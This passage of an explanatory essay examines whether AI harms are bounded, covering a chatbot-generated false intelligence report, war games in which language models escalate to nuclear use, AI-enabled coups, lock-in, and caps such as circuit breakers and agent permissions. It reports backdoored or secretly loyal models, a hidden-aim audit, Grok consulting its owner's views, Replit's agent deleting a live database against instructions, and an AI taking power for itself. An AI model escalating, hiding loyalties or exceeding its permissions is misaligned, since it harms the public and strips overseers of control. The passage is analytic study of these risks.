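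The limit on the harm from a single event may also depend on how much harm has already accumulated. Banks, for example, can stop a fraud only if staff investigate reports. If repeated small harms weaken such defences, a later event may exceed a limit that held for years.

For most fraud and many everyday mistakes by AI agents, it is probably enough that the harm from each event is limited, because the losses don't damage society's ability to recover. For election fakes, biased official decisions and the handover of skilled work to AI, we also need to check whether trust, institutions and skills recover between events. Some of these checks are easy. A hospital, for example, can switch off its AI scheduling system for a day and see whether the staff can still run the wards.

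## Can a small AI error set off a war?

A single small error can also end in catastrophe if people respond to it with force. In June 1914, a driver in Sarajevo took a wrong turn and stopped the Austrian archduke's car near one of the men who had come to kill him, who shot him. Austria-Hungary blamed Serbia for the murder, Russia mobilised in Serbia's defence, and Germany declared war on Russia. At least 15 million people died in the First World War.

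Almost all of this damage came from governments responding to one another, rather than from the driver's mistake itself. Historians still argue about whether another incident would have started the war anyway.

Escalation, like the spread of a disease, has a threshold. If each side in a crisis answers the other's last move with 80% as much force, the exchange dies down. If each side answers with 120%, the twentieth response is 38 times as large as the first move. An initial error a tenth of the size would lead to the same result about 13 moves later. Limiting the size of the error therefore doesn't limit the outcome, which depends on how people and machines respond.

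### The Chinese ship

In spring 2026, during the war with Iran, an intelligence report circulated in the US military that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, reported for CNN on 18 September that the claim was false and came from AI.

Ynetnews' *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* repeats CNN's report that an analyst at Special Operations Command entered information about the ship's cargo manifest into a chatbot. The chatbot combined public sources with secret signals intelligence and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the findings into a standard intelligence report, and circulated it.

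According to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*, commanders were preparing to intercept the ship, with military aircraft already in the air and an armed boarding party getting ready, when officials looked more closely at the analyst's report. They found that the analyst had used an AI chatbot and that it was wrong, so they called off the operation.

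The second use of AI may have mattered as much as the first. People know that a chatbot's answer may be wrong, but a report in the usual format looks as if an analyst has already checked it.

The story rests on four unnamed sources. Hindustan Times' *US military AI blunder* attributes the detail about the boarding party to only two of them. The Pentagon did not comment, and CNN could not find out what the ship was carrying or whether the chatbot was a commercial product. Other news outlets have repeated CNN's account without confirming it independently.

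A similar mistake in 1993 gives reason to doubt the source who told CNN that the report "almost started a war". American officials wrongly believed that another Chinese ship, the Yinhe, was taking ingredients for chemical weapons to Iran. The US Navy followed it for weeks, until an inspection in Saudi Arabia found no such chemicals. China was furious, but nobody fired a shot. The case is only partly reassuring, because an armed boarding in the middle of a war would have been more dangerous, and China's navy is much stronger than it was in 1993.

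CNN's sources said that similar errors had happened before, and that the military has no single standard for checking what AI produces. This gap is serious because so many personnel use AI. TechRadar's *A chatbot wrongly identified a Chinese ship's cargo as nuclear materials* reports that more than 1.3 million personnel used the Pentagon's AI service, GenAI.mil, and wrote tens of millions of prompts in five months. Suppose they wrote 20 million, and one in a million led to a dangerous falsehood in an official report. That would produce 20 false reports, and if checks caught 95% of them, one would still get through. These rates are invented, but they show why checks must be very reliable even when mistakes are rare.

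### The Soviet false alarm of 1983

On 26 September 1983, the Soviet Union's early-warning satellites signaled that the United States had launched a nuclear missile, and then four more. Tensions were already high. Less than four weeks earlier, a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner and killed all 269 people on board.

The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, had only minutes to decide what to tell his superiors, and he told them it was a false alarm. He doubted that a real American attack would start with only five missiles, he did not fully trust the new satellite system, and ground radar had not confirmed the launches. Investigators later concluded that sunlight reflected from high clouds had set off the satellite system's alarm.

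Petrov could not have launched a counterattack himself. His superiors would have had to believe the warning and decide to act on it, so nobody knows how close the world came to nuclear war.

Unlike the American commanders of 2026, he knew that his warning came from a machine and what kinds of mistake it might make. The commanders had a document that looked like a colleague's work, but they had more time to check, since a cargo ship takes days or weeks to reach port and a missile from the United States would reach Russia in about half an hour.

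### Language models in war games

AI could also make a crisis worse by recommending too strong a response. To study this, researchers had language models play national leaders in a simulated crisis.

In an early experiment, Rivera and colleagues (2024) simulated eight imaginary countries for 14 turns, with the same model running all eight. The five models they tested this way are now long out of date. All five tended to escalate, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Lamparth and colleagues (2024) compared language models with 214 national security experts in an imaginary crisis between the United States and China. According to Payne's summary in *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts.

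Payne ran a longer and more elaborate test with Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash. The models played 21 games, totaling 329 turns, as leaders of rival nuclear powers. In each turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the other's next move, announced what they intended to do and chose what they would actually do without seeing the other's choice. Their 30 options ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war.

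In 95% of the games, both sides sent nuclear signals, such as putting forces on alert. The table shows how often each model went further.

| Model | Reached the level of tactical nuclear use | Reached the level of strategic nuclear threats | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

Tactical weapons are meant for military targets on or near the battlefield, and strategic weapons are meant for the enemy's homeland. Each model filled only 14 places in the tournament, including both sides of a game against itself, so 7% is one case. A model that jumped straight to a strategic threat also seems to count as having reached the tactical level, even if it fired nothing.

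No model made a concession, although eight of the options were concessions. The mildest move any model chose was to return to the starting position. Payne also found that threats more often led the other side to escalate than to comply.

GPT-5.2 lost every game without a deadline, usually by holding back, but won 75% of those with one. The median of its highest escalation level in each game rose from 175 without a deadline to 900 with one, on a scale where 1,000 is all-out nuclear war. Gemini had noted that GPT-5.2 often did less than it threatened. On two turns when all-out war began, Gemini had predicted that GPT-5.2 would stop short of it. Payne acknowledges that the games with deadlines also had different scenarios, so the deadline may not explain the whole change.

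The program running the games occasionally caused accidents that resemble the small errors in this section. It replaced a player's choice with a more aggressive one, and only that player knew it was an accident. Payne writes in the main text that both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars started this way, after the model had chosen a final nuclear warning in one game and a wider nuclear campaign in the other. But in some footnotes, Payne writes that the model chose all-out war itself.

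If the main text is right, the accidents were disastrous because GPT-5.2 had already escalated so far that one more step was enough. But both games ended on the turn when the accident happened, so we can't tell whether an opponent would have recognised it as an accident and held back.

### How much do the games prove?

Human players may take risks in a game that they would never take with real cities, because nothing is at stake. A language model receives both games and real crises as text, so whether it would also act differently in a real crisis depends on whether it treats the text as a game.

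Presenting the decision as a game does seem to affect the answers. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (2026) found that several models refused to answer when asked directly whether to launch a nuclear attack, but all nine took part when the same decision was presented as a move in an academic game. The games may therefore exaggerate how readily a model would recommend a real attack. But an official who wanted a recommendation could get around a refusal by rewording the question.

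To test how much wording matters, the same researchers gave every model an identical history of nine rounds of escalation and asked it to choose the tenth move, changing only the language of the prompt. If translating a question can change the answer, a percentage from one set of prompts is not a fixed property of a model. Payne's prompts also described a contest between two superpowers, one of them with a leader who tolerates risk, which may have encouraged aggression. Other tests could give models more opportunity for restraint. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026), for example, includes scenarios about arms control and preventing the spread of nuclear weapons.

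Human leaders also escalate, and Payne's tournament had no human players for comparison. People make terrible mistakes without AI, too. During the Iran war, an American missile hit an elementary school and killed more than 150 people. Albergotti (2026) reports in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that former military officials and others familiar with the bombing campaign blamed people, though critics had suspected AI.

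The games are good evidence that a model can be restrained in one situation and ruthless in another, so a few reassuring tests are not enough to trust it with military advice. Researchers can't reliably estimate the likelihood of a real war from these games. They would need to compare officials who use AI with officials who don't, under the same pressure.

### Could AI prevent false alarms?

AI might also help people find errors before they act on them. A program could compare a satellite warning with radar data in seconds, or trace each claim in an intelligence report back to its source. Such a check might have exposed the mistake about the Chinese ship before any aircraft took off.

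The check shouldn't be prone to the same errors as the system it checks. Language models often make the same mistakes, so a second chatbot might have agreed with the first about the cargo. Radar was useful to Petrov because sunlight on clouds could not cause the same false alarm on radar.

Militaries may also use the time AI saves to act sooner. In *False AI-generated US intelligence highlights urgent need for China-US cooperation* (Feng, 2026), Shen Yi of Fudan University warns of the risks when speed takes precedence over verification. The article appeared in a Chinese state newspaper, but some Americans have the same worry. One of CNN's sources said AI "allows you to get to a bad idea faster", and intelligence veterans told CNN analysts are under growing pressure to produce reports quickly.

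### What could stop the chain

The operation against the ship was stopped because people had **time to check**. A military can create more time by requiring someone to verify the original evidence before an operation begins. Nuclear powers can also keep some weapons where a first strike cannot destroy them, such as on submarines. Their leaders can then wait to see whether a warning is real, because they could still retaliate after an attack.

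**Human control over nuclear weapons** would keep an AI system from launching them by itself. In November 2024, US President Joe Biden and Chinese President Xi Jinping affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. The statement is not legally binding and provides for no inspections, but it was the two countries' first public agreement on this.

It also covers only the final decision. In the Chinese ship case, people made every decision and still nearly acted on false information. Arms Control Association's *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control* warns that AI could give leaders false confidence in what they know about a crisis. It recommends that governments examine AI throughout the decision-making process, including in conventional weapons and sensors that feed information into it. CNA's *Artificial Intelligence in Nuclear Operations*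 (2023) similarly calls for special precautions for AI in nuclear operations, along with work on the problems that nuclear and other military uses of AI share.

Hotlines let one government explain an accident before the other responds. Washington and Moscow set one up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis. On 25 September 2026, a week after CNN published its story about the ship, the United States announced a channel with China for AI incidents, along with regular talks on AI. Axios reported that the agreement followed a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping.

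A hotline helps only if the other government answers the call and believes what it hears. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. When China denied that the Yinhe was carrying chemicals for weapons, the dispute continued until inspectors had searched the ship. The new channel would be more useful if the two countries also agreed in advance on how to check each other's claims.

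None of these measures reliably stops every path from a false report to a nuclear war. Researchers led by Lili Xia estimated in 2022 that a full-scale nuclear war between the United States and Russia could kill more than 5 billion people, mostly through famine, as smoke blocked the sunlight that crops need. Scientists dispute how much smoke would reach the upper atmosphere, so the toll could be much lower. Even with a lower toll, the countries that fought might never recover. An AI error that leads only to a mistaken search of a ship is therefore bounded, but one that starts a confrontation between nuclear powers is potentially unbounded, however small the error.

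## Can an AI harm that kills no one be impossible to reverse?

In May 1926, army officers took power in Portugal almost without a fight. The dictatorship that followed lasted until April 1974, when a younger group of officers overthrew it in a day. A count of the deaths and damage on the day of the 1926 coup would have been close to zero, yet the Portuguese lost free elections for nearly half a century.

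A ruler with capable AI might not need officers, so there might be nobody able to do what the younger officers did. The AI researcher Yoshua Bengio told Transformer in February 2026 that such questions of power get less attention than they deserve. Entrenched rule is hard to place in a ranking of disasters by death toll, because the people living under it may be safe and even prosperous.

### What a count of losses leaves out

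International law has long treated irreversibility separately from size. The 1992 Rio Declaration, quoted in legal scholar Cass Sunstein's *The Paralyzing Principle* (2002), applies to threats of "serious or irreversible damage". His later article *Irreversible and Catastrophic* (2006) proposes a different rule for each kind of harm. For catastrophic risks, it recommends special precautions against the worst case, partly because people underestimate how much a very large loss matters. For irreversible harms whose size or likelihood regulators know little about, it recommends that they pay to keep the option of preventing the harm later.

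An invented example shows what that option is worth. Suppose a government can automate a public service for a benefit of 30, with a one in five chance of causing a loss of 100 that nobody can undo. Going ahead has an expected value of 30 − 20 = 10. Waiting a year reduces the benefit to 28, but suppose the government would then know whether the plan is harmful and could drop it if so. Waiting is therefore worth 0.8 × 28 = 22.4. If the government could instead reverse a bad result promptly and end up only 5 worse off, going ahead would be worth 0.8 × 30 − 0.2 × 5 = 23. Being able to undo the mistake makes going ahead slightly better than waiting, even though the plan and the odds are the same.

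### Time, cost and power

Sunstein (2018), in *Irreparability as Irreversibility*, describes a loss as irreparable if nothing can restore the earlier situation, or if people cannot do enough to restore it. Whether they can do enough depends on how long a reversal would take, what it would cost, and who would have the power to attempt it.

Repairing the harm from the Dutch benefits affair was slow and expensive, but the government had the power to try and eventually did. A theft of fingerprints can't be undone, because people can't replace them. In 2015, the US government disclosed that hackers had taken the fingerprints of 5.6 million people from its personnel office. Agencies can still prevent much of the harm from such a theft by no longer accepting a fingerprint as sufficient proof of identity.

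In Portugal, the reversal was quick and involved few deaths. The secret police killed four civilians on the day the dictatorship fell, and the first free elections took place a year later. The regime had lasted so long because its opponents lacked the power to remove it and the people who had that power did not try. The time and loss of life needed to reverse a political harm are therefore a poor guide to its severity unless one also asks who could act, since a reversal that would take a day may never happen if nobody can carry it out.

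### Why rulers need people who can refuse

A ruler needs other people to arrest protesters, collect taxes and run the power stations. In March 1920, rebel troops occupied Berlin and installed a new government. Civil servants ignored its orders, workers across Germany went on strike, and the new government collapsed within a week. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners sent an elite unit against the Russian parliament, but its officers refused to storm the building, and the coup failed on its third day.

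Soldiers who refuse orders do not always stop a ruler. In 1989, a Chinese general refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Beijing, and the government replaced him and sent the troops in anyway. But even a ruler who finds willing soldiers needs many of them, and people to watch everyone else. In East Germany, the secret police had about 90,000 staff and twice as many informants for a population of 16 million, and they still could not save the government.

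If AI systems could fight, keep watch and do office work, a ruler would need far fewer willing people. As in gradual disempowerment, states would also have less reason to serve their citizens. The difference is that someone wants the result of a coup and will defend it. Tom Davidson, a researcher at Forethought in Oxford, told 80,000 Hours that coups have been common where people could get away with them, and that democracy has been the exception in history.

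Some AI developers share part of this concern. According to The Decoder, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in January 2026 that his main worry about autonomous weapons was too few "fingers on the button", meaning that too few people would control them.

### Three ways AI could help someone seize power

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) describes three developments that could let a small group, or even one person, take over a country.

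One example is an AI workforce that is openly loyal to a single leader. A president might automate much of the army and civil service for ordinary reasons, such as saving money or keeping up with a rival, and have the systems built to follow the president's orders. If the president later cancelled an election, they would not need soldiers to go along with it. An elected leader could also use such systems to gradually weaken courts and the legislature.

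A company executive, or an intruder with access to the training process, could also train a model to behave normally while secretly serving one person. If the company then used that model to help build its successors, the model could pass the loyalty on to them, and later to systems the company sold to the army. The plotters would not need to control every system, since past coups have succeeded with a few battalions when the rest of the army stood aside.

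The remaining route is exclusive access to the strongest models. The people who control the leading AI project could use it to plan a coup, design weapons and break into an opponent's computers before anybody else had a comparable system. Their lead could grow if they also used the models to speed up their research.

Two experiments provide some evidence about hidden loyalties. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when told the year was 2023 and to insert weaknesses when told it was 2024. Standard safety training did not remove this behaviour. In a later exercise, three of four teams of auditors discovered a hidden aim that colleagues had trained into a model. The team that failed could only talk to the model, while the others could also examine its internals and training data. Outside inspectors would therefore need much more access than customers have. Neither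 experiment involved a model in public use or loyalty to a person.

Favouritism can also arise by accident. In July 2025, users noticed that the chatbot Grok 4 sometimes looked up the opinions of Elon Musk, the owner of the company that made it, before answering controversial questions. The company then changed Grok's instructions. The searches were easy to spot because Grok displayed them, but anyone who built in loyalty deliberately would presumably hide it better.

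### Why the result could last

The harm from a successful coup is irreversible only if the regime lasts, and most dictatorships eventually end. *AGI and Lock-in*, a 2022 paper by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman, argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do essentially all the mental work people do, could make institutions last far longer. *What is lock-in* quotes Finnveden's definition, under which a property of the world is locked in if it will very probably stay the same for a very long time.

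The argument covers the things that have ended or changed institutions in the past, and whether AGI could prevent each one. The table lists the main ones with historical examples.

| What ends or changes an institution | Example | What AGI might change |
|---|---|---|
| The ruler dies | Spain held free elections within two years of Francisco Franco's death in 1975 | A system with the ruler's aims could go on applying them |
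| Soldiers, officials or workers refuse | Berlin in 1920, Moscow in 1991 | Automated forces and offices would have no reason to refuse |
| Later generations reinterpret the rules | The US Supreme Court allowed racial segregation in 1896 and rejected it for schools in 1954 | A system could preserve exactly what the founders meant |
| A foreign power defeats it | Germany in 1945 | Nothing, unless no rival is strong enough to win |

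This argument depends largely on digital storage. A computer can keep many copies of an AI system in different places, compare them and repair any that have changed. The institution could then consult an unaltered version of its founders' instructions whenever a dispute arose. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* compares this to asking the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton what the American constitution means and treating their answers as final. The same essay describes death as a natural brake on any set of values, but digital minds would not age.

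Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman conclude that an institution of this kind could pursue its aims for millions of years or longer. This is a very strong claim, because an even chance of lasting a million years requires an annual risk of collapse of about 1 in 1.4 million. But a regime could be ruinous without lasting that long. A regime with a 2% chance of falling each year has about an even chance of lasting 35 years. If AGI cut that annual chance to 1 in 10,000, the regime would have an even chance of lasting about 7,000 years, which is permanent for anyone now alive and for their grandchildren.

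Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* argues that institutions enforced by AGI, and a global concentration of power, are fairly likely to arise within our lifetimes and to have extremely persistent effects. Many people who think about the very long term have instead assumed that only extinction has effects that last so long, because later events wash out the effects of everything else.

### Would such a regime really be permanent?

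Every earlier claim of this sort has proved wrong. Adolf Hitler's supporters spoke of a thousand-year empire, but it lasted twelve years, and few experts expected the Soviet Union to disappear when it did. Supporters of the lock-in argument can reply that these regimes depended on people and that regimes run on AI would not. However, nobody has run an institution on AI systems for even a decade, so the table's last column consists of predictions. If a regime's army and offices all ran on copies of one model, a single flaw could also disable them all at once or let an enemy take control of them.

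The ruler would also have to trust the AI. *Extreme power concentration*, which warns of states more stable and totalitarian than any before, starts from the assumption that AI reliably does what its operators want. The break-ins of 2026 show that developers cannot yet count on this. A reader's comment on *AI-enabled coups* points out that someone who relied on AI to seize power could hardly use people to keep the AI in check, so a system with other aims could easily take power for itself. This risk might deter a cautious plotter. If it did not, the public would still have lost control, and it would matter little to them whether a person or an AI had taken it.

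Rival states are a more solid obstacle. *AGI and Lock-in* itself assumes that an institution has unchallenged military and economic dominance, or that most of the world's powers agree to set it up. No country has such dominance now. Foreign governments can shelter exiles, impose sanctions and, in the extreme, invade, but they do not always do so. One family has ruled North Korea since 1948, and its neighbours have good reasons not to attack a nuclear-armed state. Rivalry between states therefore makes a permanent world government unlikely, but it protects the people of any one country much less.

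Capable models also tend to spread. *Mythos and AI-enabled coups*, a 2026 forum post, expects other companies and eventually open models to match the hacking ability of Anthropic's Claude Mythos. This would end any one group's exclusive access but, the post adds, would also reduce the number of people needed to disrupt a government at a critical moment. A plotter may need an advantage for only a few days, so a rival model arriving six months later could be too late to prevent a coup. It might still help people undo one if they had the chips to run it.

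The most divisive objection is that some concentration of power may be necessary. If a strong model can help people start a pandemic, letting only a few organisations use it could prevent a disaster that is also irreversible. Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, accepts that these dangers are real and that the instinct to centralise access can seem reasonable. But he argues that this instinct is leading to a handful of private companies deciding who can work on the most advanced AI. He wants a shared research base with enough resources to compete with them. This would make access less exclusive, but each extra group with a dangerous model could misuse or lose it.

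The two goals conflict less than they seem to, because the danger of entrenchment comes mainly from control that nobody outside can check or take away. A few companies could keep the most dangerous models away from the public while courts, legislators and outside inspectors could see how those companies used the models and make them stop.

For now, the harm from power seized with the help of AI is bounded, because rulers still depend on people who can refuse to obey. Such refusal may take decades to end a regime, as it did in Portugal, but a society can recover afterwards. If AI replaced most of those people, the harm to that country could become unbounded, because nobody has identified another reliable way to remove an entrenched ruler. Entrenchment across the whole world is much less likely, because every major rival would have to fall or give in, but it would leave no outside power to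 attempt a reversal.

### Which lasting arrangements are harms?

Permanence alone is no reason to object to an arrangement. The German constitution forbids any amendment that would affect its protection of human dignity, a rule its drafters deliberately included after the Nazi dictatorship. Many people would gladly make the abolition of slavery permanent in the same way. Finnveden's definition of lock-in covers a lasting democracy as well as a lasting tyranny.

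People also disagree about societies that their own members like. *What is lock-in* describes the philosopher Toby Ord's idea of a "desired dystopia", in which people want the world they live in but are misguided, and that world falls far short of what they could have achieved. A critic could fairly ask who is entitled to tell contented people that they are mistaken.

One partial test of reversibility is whether the people living under an arrangement could change it if they came to reject it. Rule by someone with an automated army fails this test, even if most citizens currently approve. An unamendable protection of human dignity also fails, because people could not change it legally, but many would accept that. The test can identify an arrangement that is hard to reverse, but deciding whether it is a harm still requires a judgement about its value.

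### A company that dominates a market

Market dominance is a milder form of concentrated power. *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* reports that Nvidia had 83% of the market for AI chips, by value, in the first quarter of 2026, and that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes around 90% of the world's most advanced semiconductors. Companies this dominant can harm customers by charging high prices or refusing to supply them.

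Building a rival to TSMC would take years, and a single advanced chip factory can cost more than $20 billion, but many people have the power to try. Large customers can design their own chips, as Google does, and governments can pay for new factories or break a company up, as the United States did with Standard Oil in 1911. TSMC itself overtook Intel, which had led chip manufacturing for decades. The harm from market dominance is therefore bounded and can be reversed, though slowly.

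A small country that buys its AI from abroad has fewer options. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Balance of Power* warns that technology companies could cut weaker states off from data, computing power or models in a dispute. Such a country could not break up a foreign supplier and might take many years to find another. The delay would probably make it poorer, but it could keep its elections, courts and schools, so the harm would still be bounded. The harm would no longer be bounded if the same supplier ran the country's police and army, because people who wanted to end the contract could no longer be sure they were able to.

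## Can an open-ended harm be given a limit by design?

A shop that puts a guard on its door is using prevention, which makes harmful events rarer, and it will avoid some robberies. If it instead moves its cash to a safe every hour, it may be robbed as often as before, but each thief will get at most an hour's takings. The safe acts as a cap, a limit deliberately built into a system on how much harm one event can do.

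### What a cap does to a heavy tail

Suppose every loss is at least $1,000 and the tail index is 1, so a loss ten times as large is a tenth as likely. One loss in a thousand exceeds $1 million, and one in a million exceeds $1 billion. Losses between $1,000 and $10,000 add about $2,300 to the average, and so does every further tenfold range of sizes. Because losses have no maximum size, the average is infinite. Preventing half of the losses would still leave an infinite expected total.

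A cap makes the average loss finite. Every loss is at least $1,000, and the chance that it reaches any higher amount *x* is 1,000/*x*. If no loss can exceed *c* dollars, adding up these chances for each dollar up to the cap gives an average of 1,000 × (1 + ln(*c*/1,000)). That is about $7,900 with a cap of $1 million and about $14,800 with a cap of $1 billion.

Raising the cap a thousandfold therefore less than doubles the average, although it makes the worst loss a thousand times as large. A company that looks only at average costs will see little reason to keep its caps low. The cap affects the average more when the tail is heavier. With a tail index of 0.74, which Henderson and colleagues estimated for cyber events, the same two caps give averages of about $20,300 and $137,000.

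This arithmetic holds only if the cap stops the harm itself. An insurance policy that pays at most $1 million caps only the insurer's loss, and somebody else bears the rest. Xu and colleagues similarly distinguish between transferring a loss to an insurer and preventing it by stopping an agent before it acts.

### Trading halts after the 1987 crash

Financial markets have decades of experience with caps. The Working Group on Financial Markets' *Working Group Staff Report on Circuit Breakers* reports that the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large American companies, fell by 22.6% on 19 October 1987. The New York Stock Exchange had no rule for halting trade in such a fall, according to the Chicago Fed's *Circuit Breakers* (1998). The Chicago exchange that ran S&P 500 futures, which are contracts that follow the index, had at first set a daily limit of 3% but removed it in 1983.

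Some trading stopped anyway, in a disorderly way. Orders overwhelmed the New York exchange's computers, payments between banks stalled, and lenders did not know which clearing houses could pay their debts. At one point, two Chicago exchanges suspended trading because more than a fifth of the underlying stocks were not trading in New York.

In October 1988, the New York Stock Exchange introduced circuit breakers, which would halt trading for an hour if the Dow fell 250 points and for two hours if it fell 400. These halts give people time to arrange payments and find buyers, but they do not cap the total loss, because prices can keep falling when trading resumes. *Report of the Market-Wide Circuit Breaker (“MWCB”) Working Group* (2021) examines four market-wide halts in March 2020. The S&P 500 still lost about a third of its value between February and late March that year.

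A halt can also make matters worse. China introduced market-wide trading halts in January 2016 and suspended them after four days. BloombergQuint's *Do ‘Circuit Breakers’ Calm Markets or Panic Them?* reports that critics blamed them for feeding panic selling. Traders who expect a halt have a reason to sell while they still can.

Limits can also cause trouble when they differ between linked markets. In 1998, S&P 500 futures could fall by at most 20% in a day, while the New York Stock Exchange let stocks fall by 30%. The Chicago Fed describes a trader who holds futures to offset possible losses on stocks. If stocks fell 30%, the futures would cover only the first 20%, and the trader would have to find money for the rest during a crash.

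### The crash of 6 May 2010

By 2010, a 10% fall in the Dow would halt the whole American stock market. During that year's flash crash, the Dow was down 9.16% at its lowest point, so the halt never started. Mary Schapiro, who chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the regulator of American stock markets, told the Senate this in *Examining the Causes and Lessons of the May 6th Market Plunge* (Schapiro, 2010).

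The New York exchange also had a rule that slowed trading in any stock whose price moved sharply, but other exchanges kept trading at normal speed. Some people thought this sent orders to exchanges with too few buyers, while others thought it gave buyers time to step in, and Schapiro had not yet reached a conclusion. Shares in Procter & Gamble, one of the largest companies in the index, briefly fell by about 36%, and one stock worth more than $40 traded at a cent.

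One limit seems to have worked. At 2:45:28 p.m., an automatic system in Chicago paused trading in S&P 500 futures for five seconds. According to the official report quoted in Mother Jones (2010), selling pressure eased during the pause and prices stabilised when trading resumed. One case isn't enough to prove that the pause caused the recovery. The pause also didn't cover individual stocks, many of which kept falling.

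*Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010), by the staff of the futures and stock market regulators (the CFTC and SEC), counts over 20,000 trades at prices more than 60% away from their levels moments before. Exchanges cancelled these trades. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* notes that many more trades at badly depressed prices stood. Under the 60% cutoff, someone who sold a $40 share for $15 got it back, but not if they sold it for $17.

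The SEC then approved a limit for individual stocks. CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) reports that exchanges had to stop trading a stock for five minutes if its price moved by 10% within five minutes. These pauses began only after a bad trade had happened. In 2013, exchanges began replacing them with price bands, which prevent trades too far from a stock's average price over the previous five minutes.

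### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

Knight Capital was a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in American shares. On 1 August 2012, a software error cost it $440 million in 45 minutes, according to *In Knight Capital fiasco, a flurry of rule changes* (Gandel, 2012). The SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) later put the loss at more than $460 million.

A technician had copied new code to seven of Knight's eight order-sending servers and missed the last one. That server still held a program that Knight had stopped using in 2003. The program had once counted the shares it traded and stopped when an order was complete, but Knight had moved the counter in 2005 without retesting the program. On 1 August, customer orders sent to the server activated the old program, which traded without stopping and made 4 million trades from 212 small orders.

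Knight had several safeguards, but none of them stopped the trading.

| Safeguard | Why it failed |
|---|---|
| A $2 million limit on the account that collected the unwanted shares | Knight had not linked it to the software that sent orders |
| A limit of 9.5% on how far an order's price could be from the market price | It did not cover orders that arrived before the market opened, including these 212 |
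| A screen showing the firm's positions | It did not show the limits or raise an alarm, and it lagged when trading was heavy |
| Automatic emails reporting an error | The system sent 97 before the market opened, but staff did not usually read them |

Knight also had no procedure for shutting down the software when it misbehaved. Staff tried to repair it while it was still trading. They removed the new code from the seven working servers, which made the old program run on those as well.

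By the end, Knight had about $6.65 billion of unwanted positions. If they had built up at the average rate, they would have passed the $2 million limit within a second, too fast for anyone to enforce it by hand. If software had enforced the limit, and the positions had lost the same share of their value, the loss would have been about $140,000.

Knight could have built such a limit. It already had automatic shutdowns for some strategies in one trading group, and an SEC rule had required automated limits for the whole firm since 2011. Knight also had a warning in October 2011, when it lost nearly $7.5 million because staff mistakenly used test data in live trading. The SEC found that Knight fixed that problem without asking whether its other systems needed better controls.

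### Limits on AI agents

Companies use similar limits for AI agents that spend money or change records. One is the spending mandate, which states what an agent may buy. In the Agent Payments Protocol, which Google announced in September 2025, users sign these mandates digitally. A user who is present approves the exact purchase, and one who is absent signs conditions in advance, such as a maximum price. A mandate caps spending only if the payment system rejects purchases outside it. Otherwise the agent can exceed it, as Knight exceeded its $2 million limit.

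Permissions control which files, accounts and tools an agent can use. They are stronger than instructions. Replit's coding agent deleted a live database despite its instructions, and Replit responded by separating development databases from live ones. Xu and colleagues argue that insurers can price an agent's mistakes only if it has a defined role with limited permissions, because insurers may learn little about a general-purpose agent's next task from its past ones.

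An approval step makes the agent wait for a person. Xu and colleagues recommend stopping an action for review when the review would reduce expected insurance claims by at least its cost. Suppose an action has a 1 in 100,000 chance of causing a $1 billion loss, and a $20 review would prevent the loss. The expected loss is $10,000, so the review is worthwhile. But if the policy pays out at most $1 million, the expected claim is only $10, and under the rule the action would go ahead without review. An insurer that follows this rule has no reason to guard against the part of a loss above the policy's limit.

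Companies can also make actions reversible, for example by holding large payments for a day or keeping deleted files for a month. This helps only if someone notices the mistake in time. Developers contain models under test with measures such as isolated computers and restricted internet access.

### Probability times severity times reach

A formula can help show what each of these limits does. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026) gives an agent's expected harm as probability × severity × reach. Nagaraj and Lee, who work in the Federal Reserve System, adapted the formula from one that banks use for bad loans.

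- *Probability* is the chance of at least one harmful action. If each step has a chance *h* of harm and the agent takes *T* steps before a review, this is 1 − (1 − *h*)^*T*.
- *Severity* is the size of the harm multiplied by the chance that nobody detects and repairs it in time.
- *Reach* is how much the agent's action can affect, such as the number of records, accounts or dollars.

Suppose an agent takes 100 steps, each with a 1 in 1,000 chance of harm. The probability of harm is 9.5%. If damage to a record costs $10 and staff repair it in time in 72% of cases, the average loss is $2.80 per record. If the agent can access 100,000 records, the expected harm is about $26,700. Restricting it to 10,000 records reduces the expected harm to about $2,700 and the worst case from $1 million to $100,000. Better repair would also reduce the expected harm, but the worst case would still be $1 million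 if the repair failed.

Under Nagaraj and Lee's formula, doubling the number of steps multiplies the probability of harm by 1 + *q*, where *q* is the chance that the agent completes the original steps safely. This factor is less than 2 if there is any risk at all, which contradicts their claim that when *h* is small, doubling the steps raises the probability "super-linearly", meaning that it more than doubles. In the example, 200 steps give a probability of 18.1%, slightly less than twice the probability for 100 steps. Longer tasks could still more than double the expected harm if they also gave the agent more access. With twice the steps and twice the records, the expected harm would be 3.8 times as large.

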